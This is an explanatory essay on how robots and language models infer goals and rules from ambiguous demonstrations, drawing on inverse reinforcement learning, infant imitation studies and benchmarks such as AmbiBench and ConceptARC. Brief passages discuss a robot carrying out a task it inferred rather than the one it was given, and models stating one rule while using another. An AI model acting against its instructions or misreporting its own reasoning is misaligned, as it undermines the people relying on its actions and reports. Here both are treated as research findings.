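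Even pure imitation leaves uncertainty about new environments. One person may wash a cup because they want it clean, and another because they love being at the sink. If all the recordings start with a dirty cup, both people produce the same ones. Given a cup that is already clean, the first person would put it on the shelf and the second would take it to the sink. A model with fixed weights responds in the same way to identical recordings, so if it predicts one person's action correctly, it gets the other's wrong. Its choice depends on what it learned in training, whether or not it contains anything like a reward.

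Researchers can also assign a reward to a model that was never trained with one. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that training a policy to imitate demonstrations by maximum likelihood, the usual method, is equivalent to a form of inverse reinforcement learning in which the reward is proportional to the log probability of each action. *Capturing Nuanced Preferences* (2025) similarly defines the reward of a language model's response as its average log-likelihood. Such a reward can help train another model to have similar preferences.

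Many rewards can explain the same model output, so a reward inferred from that output shouldn't be treated as the model's one true goal. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) presents the log probability as one representative of a class of rewards that produce the same policy. *LC-ERD* (2026) derives a reward from a language model's output scores and calls it unique, but it is unique only because the method selects the smallest reward that fits.

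In the sink example, the log-probability rewards of −0.51 and −0.91 correctly predict that the person washes the cup 60% of the time at a discount factor of 0.9. At a discount factor of 0.4, the person would wash it 48% of the time, but these rewards still predict 60% because they don't include the reward for putting a clean cup on the shelf.

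## What an end state shows and what it leaves out

In the cases so far, the observer has seen at least some of a person's actions. A household robot often sees only the result, such as a laid table or a tidy kitchen. To infer a goal from an end state, the robot has to consider every course of action that could have produced it, and people with different goals can leave a room looking the same.

The visitor who comes in late finds a red cup on the shelf and three other objects on the table. Each row below gives two histories that the visitor cannot tell apart.

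| Missing information | One history | Another history |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The person washed the cup, then wiped the shelf | The person wiped the shelf, then washed the cup |
| Method | The person held the cup by its handle | The person held the cup by its rim |
| Constraints on the way | The person walked round a wet patch of floor | The person walked straight through it |
| By-products | The person pushed the green book aside to reach the cup | The person wanted the green book in its new place |
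| Things left alone | The blue cup belongs on the table | The person never noticed the blue cup |

None of this matters if the robot only has to recreate the same scene. In another kitchen, it will move a book for no reason if it mistakes a by-product for a goal, or leave every blue cup where it is if it mistakes an oversight for a decision.

### A cracker box that was in the way

Huang, Chao and colleagues (2019), in *Motion Reasoning for Goal-Based Imitation Learning*, tried to separate goals from by-products in videos of people cooking. In their main example, a person moves a box of crackers into a storage area and then a bowl onto the stove. The person may have wanted the box in storage, or may have moved it only because it blocked the bowl's path. Because the end state and the list of actions are the same in both cases, the researchers looked at how the box moved.

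Their method compares two explanations of the first action. One is that the box should be in storage, and the other is that it should be clear of the path the bowl later takes. For each explanation g, the probability of the box's path is

P(path | g) ∝ exp(−[C(path) + C(end → g) − C(start → g)])

C(path) is the cost of the path the box took, C(start → g) is the cost of the cheapest path that would have achieved g, and C(end → g) is the cost of the remaining work. The bracket measures wasted effort, as the extra cost does in goal recognition.

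Suppose the storage area begins 1 unit from the box, but the box has to move 3 units to clear the bowl's path. The person moves it 4 units, which achieves both. That is 3 units more than storage required and 1 more than clearing the path required. With equal priors, the odds are e² to 1, or about 7 to 1, that the person was clearing the path. If we swap the two distances, the odds are about 7 to 1 for storage, because someone clearing the path could have stopped after 1 unit.

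When a move achieves both aims, the length of the path cancels out of this comparison. If the person had carried the box 10 units, into the far corner of the storage area, the waste would be 6 units greater under both explanations, so the odds would stay the same. A human onlooker, though, would probably infer that the person cared where the box went. The formula also selects only one explanation, although a person may want the box both stored and out of the way.

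To test the method, the researchers set up a mock kitchen and 24 tasks. In each task, the person cooked tomato soup or spam while a cracker box, a mustard bottle or a sugar box blocked either the pouring or the cooking. In half the tasks, the goal also included a new place for the blocking object. Four recordings of each task gave 96 videos. The table compares the facts each method listed as goals with the true goal facts.

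| Method | Listed facts that were goals | Goals that it listed | Whole goal exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| List everything true at the end | 31% | 98% | 0% |
| List everything an action achieved | 74% | 96% | 24% |
| Use statistics from other recordings | 76% | 94% | 26% |
| Path cost, storage explanation only | 90% | 84% | 29% |
| Path cost, both explanations | 88% | 91% | 47% |

The end state alone never gave the right goal, because too many other things were also true of it. Checking whether the box took an efficient path to storage helped only slightly. Most of the gain came from giving the method a specific alternative reason for the move.

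Even the best method was wrong more than half the time, and the conditions were favourable because the researchers assumed that the demonstrator was trying to make the goal clear and drew the possible goals from a known list. The percentages measure whether the inferred goal was correct, not whether a robot could carry it out. In one demonstration, however, a robot in a real kitchen cooked the spam without moving a sugar box that was already out of the way.

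### A room that people have already arranged

A robot switched on in somebody's home has no video to study, but the state of the home is evidence of what the people there want. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) point out in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. In their main example, Alice tells a robot to go to a purple door but forgets to say that it shouldn't break the vase in its way. The vase is still intact although Alice has been walking around the room, so she has probably been avoiding it.

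The researchers turned this reasoning into an algorithm called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past. They describe each state by a list of features, such as the number of broken vases, and Alice's reward is a weighted sum of these features. The weights θ are unknown. The probability of finding the room in state s₀ is

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(history | θ), summed over all histories that end in s₀.

The algorithm starts with a guess at θ and works out how Alice would have behaved, assuming that she is noisily rational in the Boltzmann sense. It then weights each history that could have produced the room's current state by its probability, and adjusts θ to make that state more probable. It repeats this until θ settles. Dynamic programming lets it add up the histories step by step instead of listing them all.

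Suppose Alice has a 50% chance of knocking the vase over each time she crosses the room if she doesn't care about vases, and never knocks it over if she does. If the vase is intact after one crossing, the probability that she cares rises from 0.5 to 0.67. If it is still intact after ten crossings, the probability is 0.999. But if the vase stands in a corner that Alice never passes, it survives whether she cares or not, and the probability stays at 0.5.

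The inferred reward is usually very high for the current state of the room, so a robot that followed it alone would tend to do nothing. Shah and colleagues therefore add it to the reward for the stated task, with a constant that sets the balance between the two.

They tested the combination in small grid worlds. The robot reached the purple door without breaking the vase. It also avoided a toy train that moved around a track, and placed no value on the train's position. A simpler method, which penalised every change to the room, made the robot break the train at once to keep it in place. In another world, the robot had no instructions, but it found two apples in a basket near some apple trees and picked more.

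The batteries test produced a by-product like the cracker box. Alice had started with two batteries and put one into the train to keep it running. The algorithm correctly inferred that she wanted the train to run, but it also inferred that she disliked batteries, since the missing battery fitted both preferences almost equally well. This did no harm in the test, because both preferences led the robot to put the other battery into the train. In a house with a drawer of spare batteries, the second preference might lead a robot to get rid of them.

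### What the robot has to know about the past

The algorithm needs to know how the world works without people. If a robot doesn't know that apples don't get into baskets on their own, a full basket is no evidence that anyone wanted apples. Shah and colleagues supplied these rules, called the dynamics, along with a list of features written by hand. They acknowledge that a robot can't learn the dynamics from a single state, so it would have to explore or get that knowledge from another source.

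The robot also needs an estimate of how long Alice has been acting. If the estimate is too short, almost any preference could explain the state of the room, because one or two actions can serve many goals. If it is too long, the robot still learns what to avoid, since a vase that has survived longer is stronger evidence that Alice avoided breaking it, but it learns less about what to do. Two apples picked in 100 steps suggest that Alice hardly cared about apples, when she only had time to pick two.

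Wrong assumptions about time also make it hard to recognise neglect. Dust settles by itself, so a robot that assumes someone has been at home for a month will take a dusty shelf as evidence that they don't mind dust. But if they have been in hospital, the dust isn't evidence of their preferences.

In one test, the robot behaved better when it did not know where Alice had started. The vase stood on the robot's route but far from any sensible route between Alice's starting point and her goal. When the robot knew her starting point, it found no evidence that she cared about the vase and broke it. When the researchers withheld her starting point, the robot avoided the vase, but only because it gave weight to walks Alice had never taken, in which she started at the purple door and would have had to step around the vase.

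Some things people value are not the result of anyone's choices. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which exists in spite of what people do. A robot that looks for signs of human effort won't infer that we want oxygen. The researchers consider this a minor problem for household robots but a potentially important one for more capable systems.

Even a correct inference can conflict with an instruction. Alice's inferred reward favours keeping the room as it is, but a new task usually requires changing something. The robot might also carry out a task it has inferred, such as picking apples, instead of the one she gave it. Shah and colleagues suggest that the robot could tell her about such conflicts and ask what to do.

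### Subgoals that nobody stated

People also leave things out when they state a goal. Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, describe a tourist who asks for a route to an art museum. The tourist doesn't know that the city has a metro and expects to cross the river and walk through the centre. A planning system sends them by metro. The tourist reaches the museum, so the end state is correct, but misses the sights along the way. They never thought to ask for those sights because they believed every route went past them.

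The paper calls a state that every successful route passes through a bottleneck. Bottlenecks depend on a person's beliefs about the world, so the river crossing is a bottleneck for the tourist but not for the planner. The researchers assume that any unstated subgoals are among the bottlenecks in the person's model of the task. They also assume that the robot has a set of possible models, but not that it knows the person's actual model.

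The robot first finds the bottlenecks in each possible model. To test a state, it puts a heavy penalty on passing through that state and a small reward on reaching the goal. If the best plan still has a positive value, some route avoids the state, so it isn't a bottleneck. The robot then works out which bottlenecks it can include in a single plan. If it can include them all, it does so without asking the person anything. Otherwise it asks about individual states, beginning with those it cannot reach, until it either has a plan that includes everything the person wants or has established that none exists.

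In simulated 4-by-4 grids, this took 2.0 to 3.3 questions on average, compared with 3.7 to 4.8 for asking about every candidate. In 8-by-8 grids, it took about 3 questions instead of nearly 12 in three of the four kinds of environment. In the fourth, a set of four rooms joined by doors, asking about every candidate also took about 3. Part of the computation for the larger grids took about five minutes.

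The researchers ran only three trials of each configuration, with simulated users who always answered correctly. Real people might not know whether they wanted to cross the river until they had missed the chance. The method also can't infer a preference about something the person knew was optional. For example, a tourist who knew about the metro and preferred to walk would have to say so.

In both this work and that of Shah and colleagues, what can be inferred about a person's preferences depends on what would have happened anyway. If the vase would have survived whatever Alice wanted, its survival is no evidence about her preferences. Likewise, if the tourist believes every route crosses the river, their silence about the river isn't evidence that they don't care about it.

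### Infants and the object of a reach

People handle many of these ambiguities without noticing them, and psychologists have studied how early this ability appears. In *Infants selectively encode the goal object of an actor's reach*, Woodward (1998) showed infants in their first year a hand repeatedly reaching for one of two toys, such as a ball on the left with a bear on the right. The goal of the reach was ambiguous because the hand ended up both on the ball and on the left each time.

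When the infants had lost interest, Woodward swapped the toys. The hand then reached either for the ball in its new place or for the bear in the old one. According to the review *Infants’ Understanding of Object-Directed Action*, infants looked longer when the hand went to the bear, even though this movement was more like the earlier ones. Researchers usually take longer looking as a sign of surprise, so the infants seem to have expected the hand to reach for the same object, not the same place.

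Swapping the toys shows whether the person's goal is an object or a place, but it doesn't rule out other goals. Feiman, Carey and Cushman (2015) point out that the person might be avoiding the bear instead of choosing the ball. Spaepen and Spelke (2007), in *Will any doll do?*, ask whether 12-month-olds take the goal to be one particular object or any object of its kind, the same uncertainty as with the red cup.

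Many laboratories have replicated the looking-time result, but a version that tracks infants' eyes during the reach has replicated less reliably. Cannon and Woodward (2012) found that 11-month-olds look ahead to the same object after a swap. In a replication across several laboratories, Ganglmayer and colleagues (2019), in *Infants' perception of goal-directed actions*, found that infants anticipated the old path instead. The two measures may reflect different processes, since Daum, Attig and colleagues (2012), in *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes*, compared them directly and found that they gave different results. An infant may therefore recognise afterwards that a reach was odd without having predicted the normal one.

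Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021), in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, gave a similar test to three neural networks. Each network was shown a simple shape moving to the same object eight times, and then the two objects changed places. A network passed if its predictions fit a move to the old object better than a move to the old place. The networks passed 26%, 48% and 48% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The network that scored 26% had mostly learned the place, while the other two tended to predict that the shape would go to whichever object was nearer. These were small networks trained only on the benchmark's own scenes, so the result reveals little about current models. But it does show that a network can train on thousands of examples of consistent preferences without learning to tell an object from its location.

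### Toddlers who complete a failed attempt

When someone succeeds, the result and the goal are the same, so an observer who copies the result looks just like one who understands the goal. *Unwilling or unable?*, a study of dogs, explains that researchers get around this by showing accidents and failures. If an attempt failed, an observer who copies the end state gets the goal wrong.

In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) showed 18-month-olds five unfamiliar objects, such as a dumbbell that came apart when pulled hard. Ten children saw an adult succeed with each object. Ten others saw the adult try three times and fail, for example by letting a hand slip off the end of the dumbbell. The adult didn't speak about the task or look disappointed. In two control groups, the adult either handled the objects in some other way or did nothing with them.

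The children who had seen only failed attempts performed the intended action in 80% of trials, compared with 76% for those who had seen the action completed and 20% to 24% in the control groups. In a second experiment, 60% of children pulled the dumbbell apart after watching a person's hands slip off it, but only 10% did so after watching a machine make the same movements. Meltzoff concluded that toddlers interpret people, but not machines, in terms of goals and intentions.

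Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002) proposed a simpler explanation in *Infants’ Behavioral Reenactment of “Failed Attempts”*. A loop that nearly lands on a hook draws attention to how the two fit together, and a child may then hang it up without thinking about what the adult wanted. They repeated the experiment with 19-month-olds and added a group that saw only the objects' initial and end states, while a screen hid the adult's actions. They also recorded what each child did first, since children often tried several things in the 20 seconds allowed.

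| What the child saw | 1995, within 20 seconds | 2002, within 20 seconds | 2002, first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful action | 76% | 76% | 60% |
| Failed attempts | 80% | 54% | 32% |
| Initial and end states only | – | 48% | 26% |
| Other handling of the objects | 20% | 25% | 12% |

Children who had seen failures did about as well as those who had never seen the adult act, and both groups usually tried something else first. If children had understood the adult's intention, we would expect them to act on it straight away. In a second experiment, 17-month-olds produced the intended action in 48% of trials after the parts were held close together, compared with 44% after failed attempts.

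These results weaken Meltzoff's conclusion without refuting it. With ten children in each group, the experiments could easily miss a real difference, and the 48% for initial and end states was not reliably higher than the 25% in the control group. The simpler explanation also does not easily explain why children rarely pulled the dumbbell apart after watching a machine move it in nearly the same way as the person. But no group saw the machine succeed, so the children may just have been less inclined to copy a machine.

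The initial state also seems to matter, because someone who sees only two halves of a dumbbell on a table can't tell that they were ever joined. Huang, Heyes and Charman report that children in Bellagamba and Tomasello's 1999 study performed the intended action less often after seeing only the end state than after seeing failed attempts.

### An odd method and occupied hands

An observer who does see the method still has to decide whether it is part of the goal. In 2002, Gergely, Bekkering and Király showed 14-month-olds an adult who switched on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. Some infants saw her do this with her hands free, while others saw her holding a blanket around herself as if cold. The infants copied the head touch more often when her hands had been free.

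Gergely and his colleagues explained this as a rational inference. An adult who uses her head when her hands are free presumably has a reason, so the method may matter. If her hands are full, she has no better option, so an infant with free hands can ignore the method. As with the cracker box, an obstacle explains an action that would otherwise look like part of the goal.

Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues first replicated the result in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants* (2012). Ten of 14 infants copied the head touch when the adult's hands were free, and 4 of 14 did when her hands were occupied. But the researchers suspected that the strange sight of an adult wrapped in a blanket had distracted infants from what she did with her head. With another group, the adult therefore wore the blanket in the same way during five minutes of play before the demonstration. Her hands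 were still occupied when she demonstrated the head touch, but 11 of 15 infants copied it.

This is strong evidence against the rational explanation, which predicts little copying whenever the hands are occupied. The opposite test gave a less clear result. When the adult's hands were free but two red smiley faces stood on the table as a distraction, 8 of 15 infants copied her, a rate between the two original results and not reliably different from either.

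Another explanation is that infants copy a movement more easily when the adult's posture matches their own. Infants who bend down to a lamp put their hands on the table for support, and the adult did so only when her hands were free. Paulus and colleagues found that infants often copied the adult when her hands were occupied but in the right position, resting on two balls on the table. Distraction could also explain that result, because infants had already seen the adult play with the balls, as Beisert and colleagues note. Another paper by Paulus and colleagues also ties copying to a matching posture, but Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012) argue in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation* that its results have other explanations.

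The dispute is only about the method. In all four groups that Beisert and colleagues tested, every infant touched the lamp with their hands, including those who copied the head touch.

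## Which rule language models take from ambiguous examples

Woodward swapped two toys so that reaching for the old object meant reaching to a new place. Researchers test language models in a similar way. They write examples in which two features predict the label equally well, then give the model a case in which the features predict different labels. The model's answer shows which feature it followed.

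AmbiBench, a benchmark by Tamkin and colleagues, builds such prompts from templates. This one follows its format:

```
Output 'X' if the sentence contains a [category withheld] and 'Y' otherwise.

The snake is in the marsh.
>X
The critic is in the theatre.
>Y
The photographer is in the jungle.
>
```

The sentence labelled X mentions an animal and an outdoor place, and the sentence labelled Y mentions neither. The last sentence in the prompt puts a human outdoors. A model that takes X to mean "animal" will answer Y, and a model that takes it to mean "outdoors" will answer X. Neither answer is wrong, so the prompt measures a preference rather than an ability. A model that answers Y may also have taken X to mean "an animal outdoors", a rule as narrow as "move a red cup".

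### Six ambiguous tasks

AmbiBench has six tasks in three pairs. In one pair, the hidden rule depends on whether the subject is human or on whether the place is indoors. In another, it depends on whether the sentence mentions a religious leader or on the pronoun's gender. In the last, it depends on whether the sentence contains a proper noun or on whether it contains a negation. In 2022, Tamkin and colleagues tested language models with up to 178 billion parameters and paid volunteers who read nearly the same text.

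In one experiment, models and volunteers saw two labelled sentences and had to label a third. When the instruction didn't name the category, people and many of the models scored about 50%, as they should with ambiguous examples. But people always answered correctly when the hidden rule was negation, probably because they noticed a "not" before they noticed a proper noun. The sample was small, with 84 people giving one answer each across six tasks and two kinds of instruction. When the instruction named the category, people were always right on five of the six tasks. The only models that came close were OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, large models trained with human feedback.

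Another experiment withheld the category but showed 20 sentences, giving the correct label after each guess. The two features vary independently, so every sentence after the first has an even chance of showing which one matters. After five sentences, the rule is still ambiguous only one time in 16. An ideal learner would soon stop making mistakes, but neither the people nor any of the models did that well. The best model, text-davinci-002, did significantly better than the 96 volunteers, some of whom may have been tired or distracted.

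Neither model size nor human feedback produced this result on its own. Without human feedback, the 175-billion-parameter Davinci model did worse than the 6.7-billion-parameter Curie. Human feedback greatly raised accuracy for Davinci-class models but lowered it for Curie-class models.

Tamkin and colleagues suspected that the human feedback data had included ambiguous prompts. They fine-tuned the ordinary Davinci model on 272 ambiguous prompts from four of the tasks and tested it on the other two. The fine-tuned model matched text-davinci-002 and seemed to beat it over the first eight sentences. A control model, fine-tuned on similar prompts in which only one feature varied, did not improve, so the gain came from practice with ambiguity rather than familiarity with the format. However, the new tasks had the same structure as the old ones, always with two possible rules.

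The same problem can appear in ordinary work. Tamkin and colleagues gave text-davinci-002 two requests to create cloud storage for people with Japanese names, each followed by a command that placed the storage in Japan. The next request was for someone without a Japanese name. The user might want all storage in Japan, or might want the location to match the person's name. The model chose a location outside Japan far more often for white American names than for Indian or Greek ones. When the prompt included one more example, with a name of the same origin and storage in Japan, the model rarely chose another location for that group of names. In a long command with many settings, a user might not notice the location.

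### Sentiment over punctuation

AmbiBench uses artificial sentences. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) applied the same design to real reviews, comments and questions. In one prompt, eight positive reviews ended in an exclamation mark and were labelled 1, while eight negative reviews ended in a full stop and were labelled 0. The researchers then tested the model on reviews in which sentiment and punctuation pointed to different labels. Text-davinci-002 followed sentiment 99.1% of the time, and the original GPT-3, which had no instruction tuning, did so 98.3% of the time.

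The original GPT-3 did not always label examples by meaning. In another task, the label could depend on whether one sentence implied another or on the kind of document the sentences came from. GPT-3 labeled by the kind of document 88.5% of the time, while text-davinci-002 labeled by implication 65.9% of the time. Si and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning had exposed text-davinci-002 to similar tasks.

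The researchers next tried to make the models follow the other feature. They changed half the examples so the two features disagreed and the label followed the intended one. Separately, they replaced 0 and 1 with meaningful labels such as "short" and "long", added an instruction, or put a one-sentence explanation after each example. The table shows how often text-davinci-002 then followed the intended feature instead of sentiment.

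| Intended feature | No help | Decisive examples | Meaningful labels | Instruction | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film or restaurant | 8% | 99% | over 99% | 99% | 74% |
| Length of the review | 1% | 24% | 72% | 19% | 57% |
| Words in capitals | 2% | 44% | 13% | 38% | 44% |
| Final punctuation | 1% | 2% | 3% | about 15% | 50% |

Almost any hint made the model sort reviews by topic, but hardly anything made it sort them by punctuation. Even the 50% with explanations is no better than guessing, because the test was evenly balanced. Most surprisingly, with decisive examples the model still followed sentiment 98% of the time, although eight reviews in the prompt contradicted it. A strong prior might explain this, but Si and colleagues also suggest that some surface features are hard for models to recognise. The weak effect of the instruction supports this second explanation, since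 a model that could easily check the last character should have followed the instruction.

The best kind of hint depended on the model. Averaged over all the alternative features, an instruction raised text-davinci-002's use of the intended feature by 24 percentage points but lowered the original GPT-3's by 2. Decisive examples raised it by 21 points for text-davinci-002 and 19 for the original GPT-3.

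### Shapes, colours and words in pictures

These models are now several generations old, but newer ones also have preferences. In *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities*, Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o and versions of Gemini and Claude on toy objects. For example, a model might learn that a green cube is a "dax" and a yellow sphere is a "fep", and then have to name a yellow cube. Answering "dax" would mean it had followed shape, and "fep" colour.

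Overall, the models favored shape, as people do from an early age. When learning a category, they favored it more strongly with photographs than with written descriptions. In an odd-one-out task, Claude showed the opposite pattern.

The order of words in written descriptions also mattered. The models were more likely to follow colour when an object was described as one "that has color red and shape cube" than as one "that has shape cube and color red". Allen and colleagues suggest that the models use the order as a clue, because people often mention the most important property first. Someone who describes the recorded trips to the shelf as "moved the red cup" may therefore influence the inferred goal without meaning to.

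The models did not always choose between the two features. In one task, they saw three objects of the same shape and colour, all with the same made-up name. With written descriptions, Claude and GPT-4o did not extend the name to objects that matched only in shape or only in colour.

A more recent study, *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026), suggests that some models barely respond to examples even when the examples settle the rule. It used pictures with conflicting content, such as a photograph of one thing with the name of another written across it. The models saw five examples, each labelled with the written word, and then a new picture. The four models had up to 12 billion parameters and answered with a single letter, without reasoning first.

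Gavrikov and colleagues found that the models went by the text at least 98% of the time when instructed to, so they could read it. After five examples, the models went by the text in only 3% to 35% of cases. Yet when asked to explain the pattern in the examples, they identified the text rule in 74% to 100% of their explanations.

Examples could even push a model toward the wrong answer. Given pairs of pictures stacked vertically, one of the smaller models named the top and bottom pictures about equally often without examples. After five examples, it named the bottom picture 95% of the time, whether the examples had pointed to the bottom or the top.

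The theorem of Xie and colleagues suggests that a model should eventually follow the examples if it is given enough of them. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) reach a similar result in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* for prompts with an unfamiliar instruction, whose influence stays fixed as examples accumulate. Their bound for a real model also includes a term for how far the model departs from the ideal predictor. Five examples in a picture prompt may be too few, or this departure may be large. Models that reason before answering might do better, since the small models could often state the rule when asked.

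### Intended and unintended rules in grid puzzles

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the two competing features. Puzzles with open-ended rules also show which rules models find for themselves. The best-known set is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC, from 2023, contains simpler puzzles built around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside".

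In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave 480 ConceptARC problems to OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The models received the grids either as images or as text that used a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour, and had to return both a finished grid and the rule behind it. The researchers classified each rule as the one the puzzle's designers intended, an unintended rule that still fitted all the examples, or a rule that did not fit them. They classified the rules people had given in an earlier study in the same way.

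The table gives the results for models that could also run Python code. The last four columns cover only the problems with a correct grid.

| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 76% | 73% | 21% | 6% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60% | 72% | 20% | 8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55% | 80% | 10% | 9% | 1% |
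| o3, images | 29% | 70% | 19% | 11% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 6% | 79% | 4% | 18% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 7% | 58% | 6% | 33% | 3% |
| People, images | 73% | 74% | 3% | 4% | 19% |

When given the tasks as text, o3 produced slightly more correct grids than people did. But 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with 7% for people. Beger and colleagues conclude that accuracy on the text version overstates how well models grasp the intended ideas.

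The size of this gap is uncertain because many of the human rules were unclear. Excluding those raises the human share to 9%. If all of them had been unintended or wrong, the share would be 26%, almost the same as o3's, which is unlikely but consistent with the human data. People also saw pictures, so they could not have used patterns in the digits, but this can't fully explain the gap because o3 had a similar share of unintended rules when given images.

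In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini, working from text, proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by colour number, and removing the first two. This rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong grid for the new case. In another puzzle, the solver had to find the lowest shape in a stack of overlapping shapes. Claude's rule was to pick the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box. That would have solved all the puzzle's test grids but would fail on a similar stack in which the lowest shape filled most of its box.

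When the models were given images, accuracy understated what they had inferred. They stated the intended rule more often than they produced a correct grid: 40% versus 29% for o3, 24% versus 6% for Gemini, and 14% versus 7% for Claude. They often misjudged the size of the grid or put an object slightly out of place.

### What a right answer shows

A correct grid is good evidence against most rules, because a random rule would almost never produce it. But it isn't evidence against a rule that gives the same grid as the intended one. More test cases help if the two rules sometimes give different grids. A rule that matches the intended one on half of all new grids has about a one-in-1,000 chance of passing ten tests, but a rule that matches on every grid of the kind tested will pass them all.

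Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) applied this stricter test in *ConceptARC at Scale*. They wrote a program that generates puzzles and used it to make 1,600 new ones based on the 16 concepts, each with three examples and ten test grids. They checked every puzzle by hand to make sure the examples determined the rule, and corrected the 6% that were faulty.

The best model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the test grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. If every grid had been equally hard and the errors independent, it would have solved all ten in about 1% of puzzles. The model therefore seems to have learned some rules and not others.

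In the remaining 70% of puzzles, the model solved some grids and failed others. It may have found a rule that works only some of the time, or it may have had the right rule and made mistakes while writing out large grids. Even with the right rule, a model that completed each grid correctly 90% of the time would get all ten right in only 35% of puzzles. The scores alone do not show how much each problem contributed.

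The number of examples may also matter. Mondorf and colleagues trained a very small network on the puzzles' examples. It solved all ten test grids in 2% of puzzles when trained on three examples per puzzle, and in 58% when trained on 24, which was more than any of the large models. This suggests that many rules fitted the three examples but failed on other grids. The network learned by changing its weights, so the result does not show that longer prompts would help language models as much.

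The researchers tested only models with openly available weights, which were well behind the best models of November 2026. Progress on ARC has been very fast. In the tests by Beger and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved about 23% of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports 95.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). The two tests used different settings, but that alone can't explain such a large improvement.

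A score of 95.8% means the model nearly always finds a rule that works on the test grids. Such a model would presumably also do much better than Qwen on ten grids per puzzle. The score doesn't show how often those rules are the intended ones, because o3 matched people on ConceptARC's text version while giving more unintended rules than they did. Better models may find the intended rule more often, or they may find more elaborate unintended rules that are harder to detect. Judging the rules of a current model, as Beger and colleagues did for o3, would help settle this.

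### Whether the stated rule is the one used

All the shares of unintended rules depend on what the models wrote, but a model may write one rule and use another, as Liu and colleagues found. Tamkin and colleagues saw something similar when they asked their best models to name the withheld category after 20 examples. The models sometimes named religious leaders or proper nouns correctly but struggled with the other categories, including ones they had sorted well. In the picture experiments, the models stated the right rule but did not follow it.

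Beger and colleagues therefore checked whether each stated rule described the grid that came with it. It did in 92% to 98% of cases, whether or not the grid was correct. This is some evidence that the models used the rules they stated, but it is weak for the correct grids, which are the ones in the table. If an intended and an unintended rule both lead to the correct grid, the grid matches whichever one the model states.

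The wrong grids are better evidence of which rule the model used. When o3 worked from text, 52% of its wrong grids came with an unintended rule that fitted all the examples. These cases make up about 13% of all the problems. If a grid is wrong in exactly the way the stated rule predicts, the model probably used that rule, since a different rule would rarely produce the same mistake. So o3 almost certainly used some of the unintended rules it stated, even if others were poor descriptions of a sound method.

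Researchers can also test for a rule without asking the model about it. Beger and colleagues suspected that models relied on the digits that stand for colours in the puzzles, so they replaced the digits with symbols such as "?" and "&" and changed nothing else. GPT-5.2's accuracy on the original ARC fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. Beger and colleagues attribute the drop to training on the digit format. Models may also read rows of digits more reliably than rows of symbols. Shuffling which digit stands for which colour would be a cleaner test, because it would keep the format and disrupt only the rules that depend on the digits' values.

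Mondorf and colleagues compared Qwen3.5-27B's internal activity across puzzles after it had read the examples. In 73% of comparisons, the model's middle layers represented two puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, more similarly than two that required different operations. For puzzles that shared a concept, such as "inside and outside", the figure was 64%. The model therefore seems to represent what happens to an object more clearly than the concept that determines which object it happens to. The researchers did not alter these representations, so they can't say whether the model relies on them to solve the puzzles.

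A model may not have a settled rule for a given puzzle. Beger and colleagues ran 48 of the text problems three times on each model. The stated rule was classified the same way all three times in only 54% to 56% of cases, although overall accuracy hardly changed. A model that states a sensible rule in one run may therefore not use it in the next.

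## When the examples contain mistakes or bad conduct

Real examples often contain mistakes. Suppose a programmer asks a model to continue a file in which two functions are meant to process every item in a list but skip the last one. The function that best matches the file would skip the last item too, but the programmer almost certainly wants one that doesn't. The model's output may depend on how it interprets the existing functions.

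| Reading of the flawed functions | What they suggest | What should come next |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction about the task | This project leaves out the last item | A function that leaves it out |
| Evidence about the world | The last item may be a blank | A function that leaves it out, if the lists do end in a blank |
| A sample of a character | The author is careless | Code with mistakes of many kinds |

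*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that a language model learns from its training text to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Bad examples in a prompt might bring out a different character.

A model that only predicts text should predict more bugs after seeing one, because a programmer who has made one mistake is more likely to make another. Suppose 90% of programmers are careful and get 2% of their functions wrong, while the rest are careless and get 30% wrong. Before the model sees any code, it should give a 4.8% probability to a bug in the first function. After one flawed function, the probability for the next rises to 20%, and after two, to 29%. Because the model is predicting what this programmer would write, it may produce a bug even if it is able to write the function correctly.

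Later training can instead favour correct code. If developers reward a model for writing programs that pass tests, adding a bug lowers the reward no matter how many the file already contains.

### Buggy code and false labels

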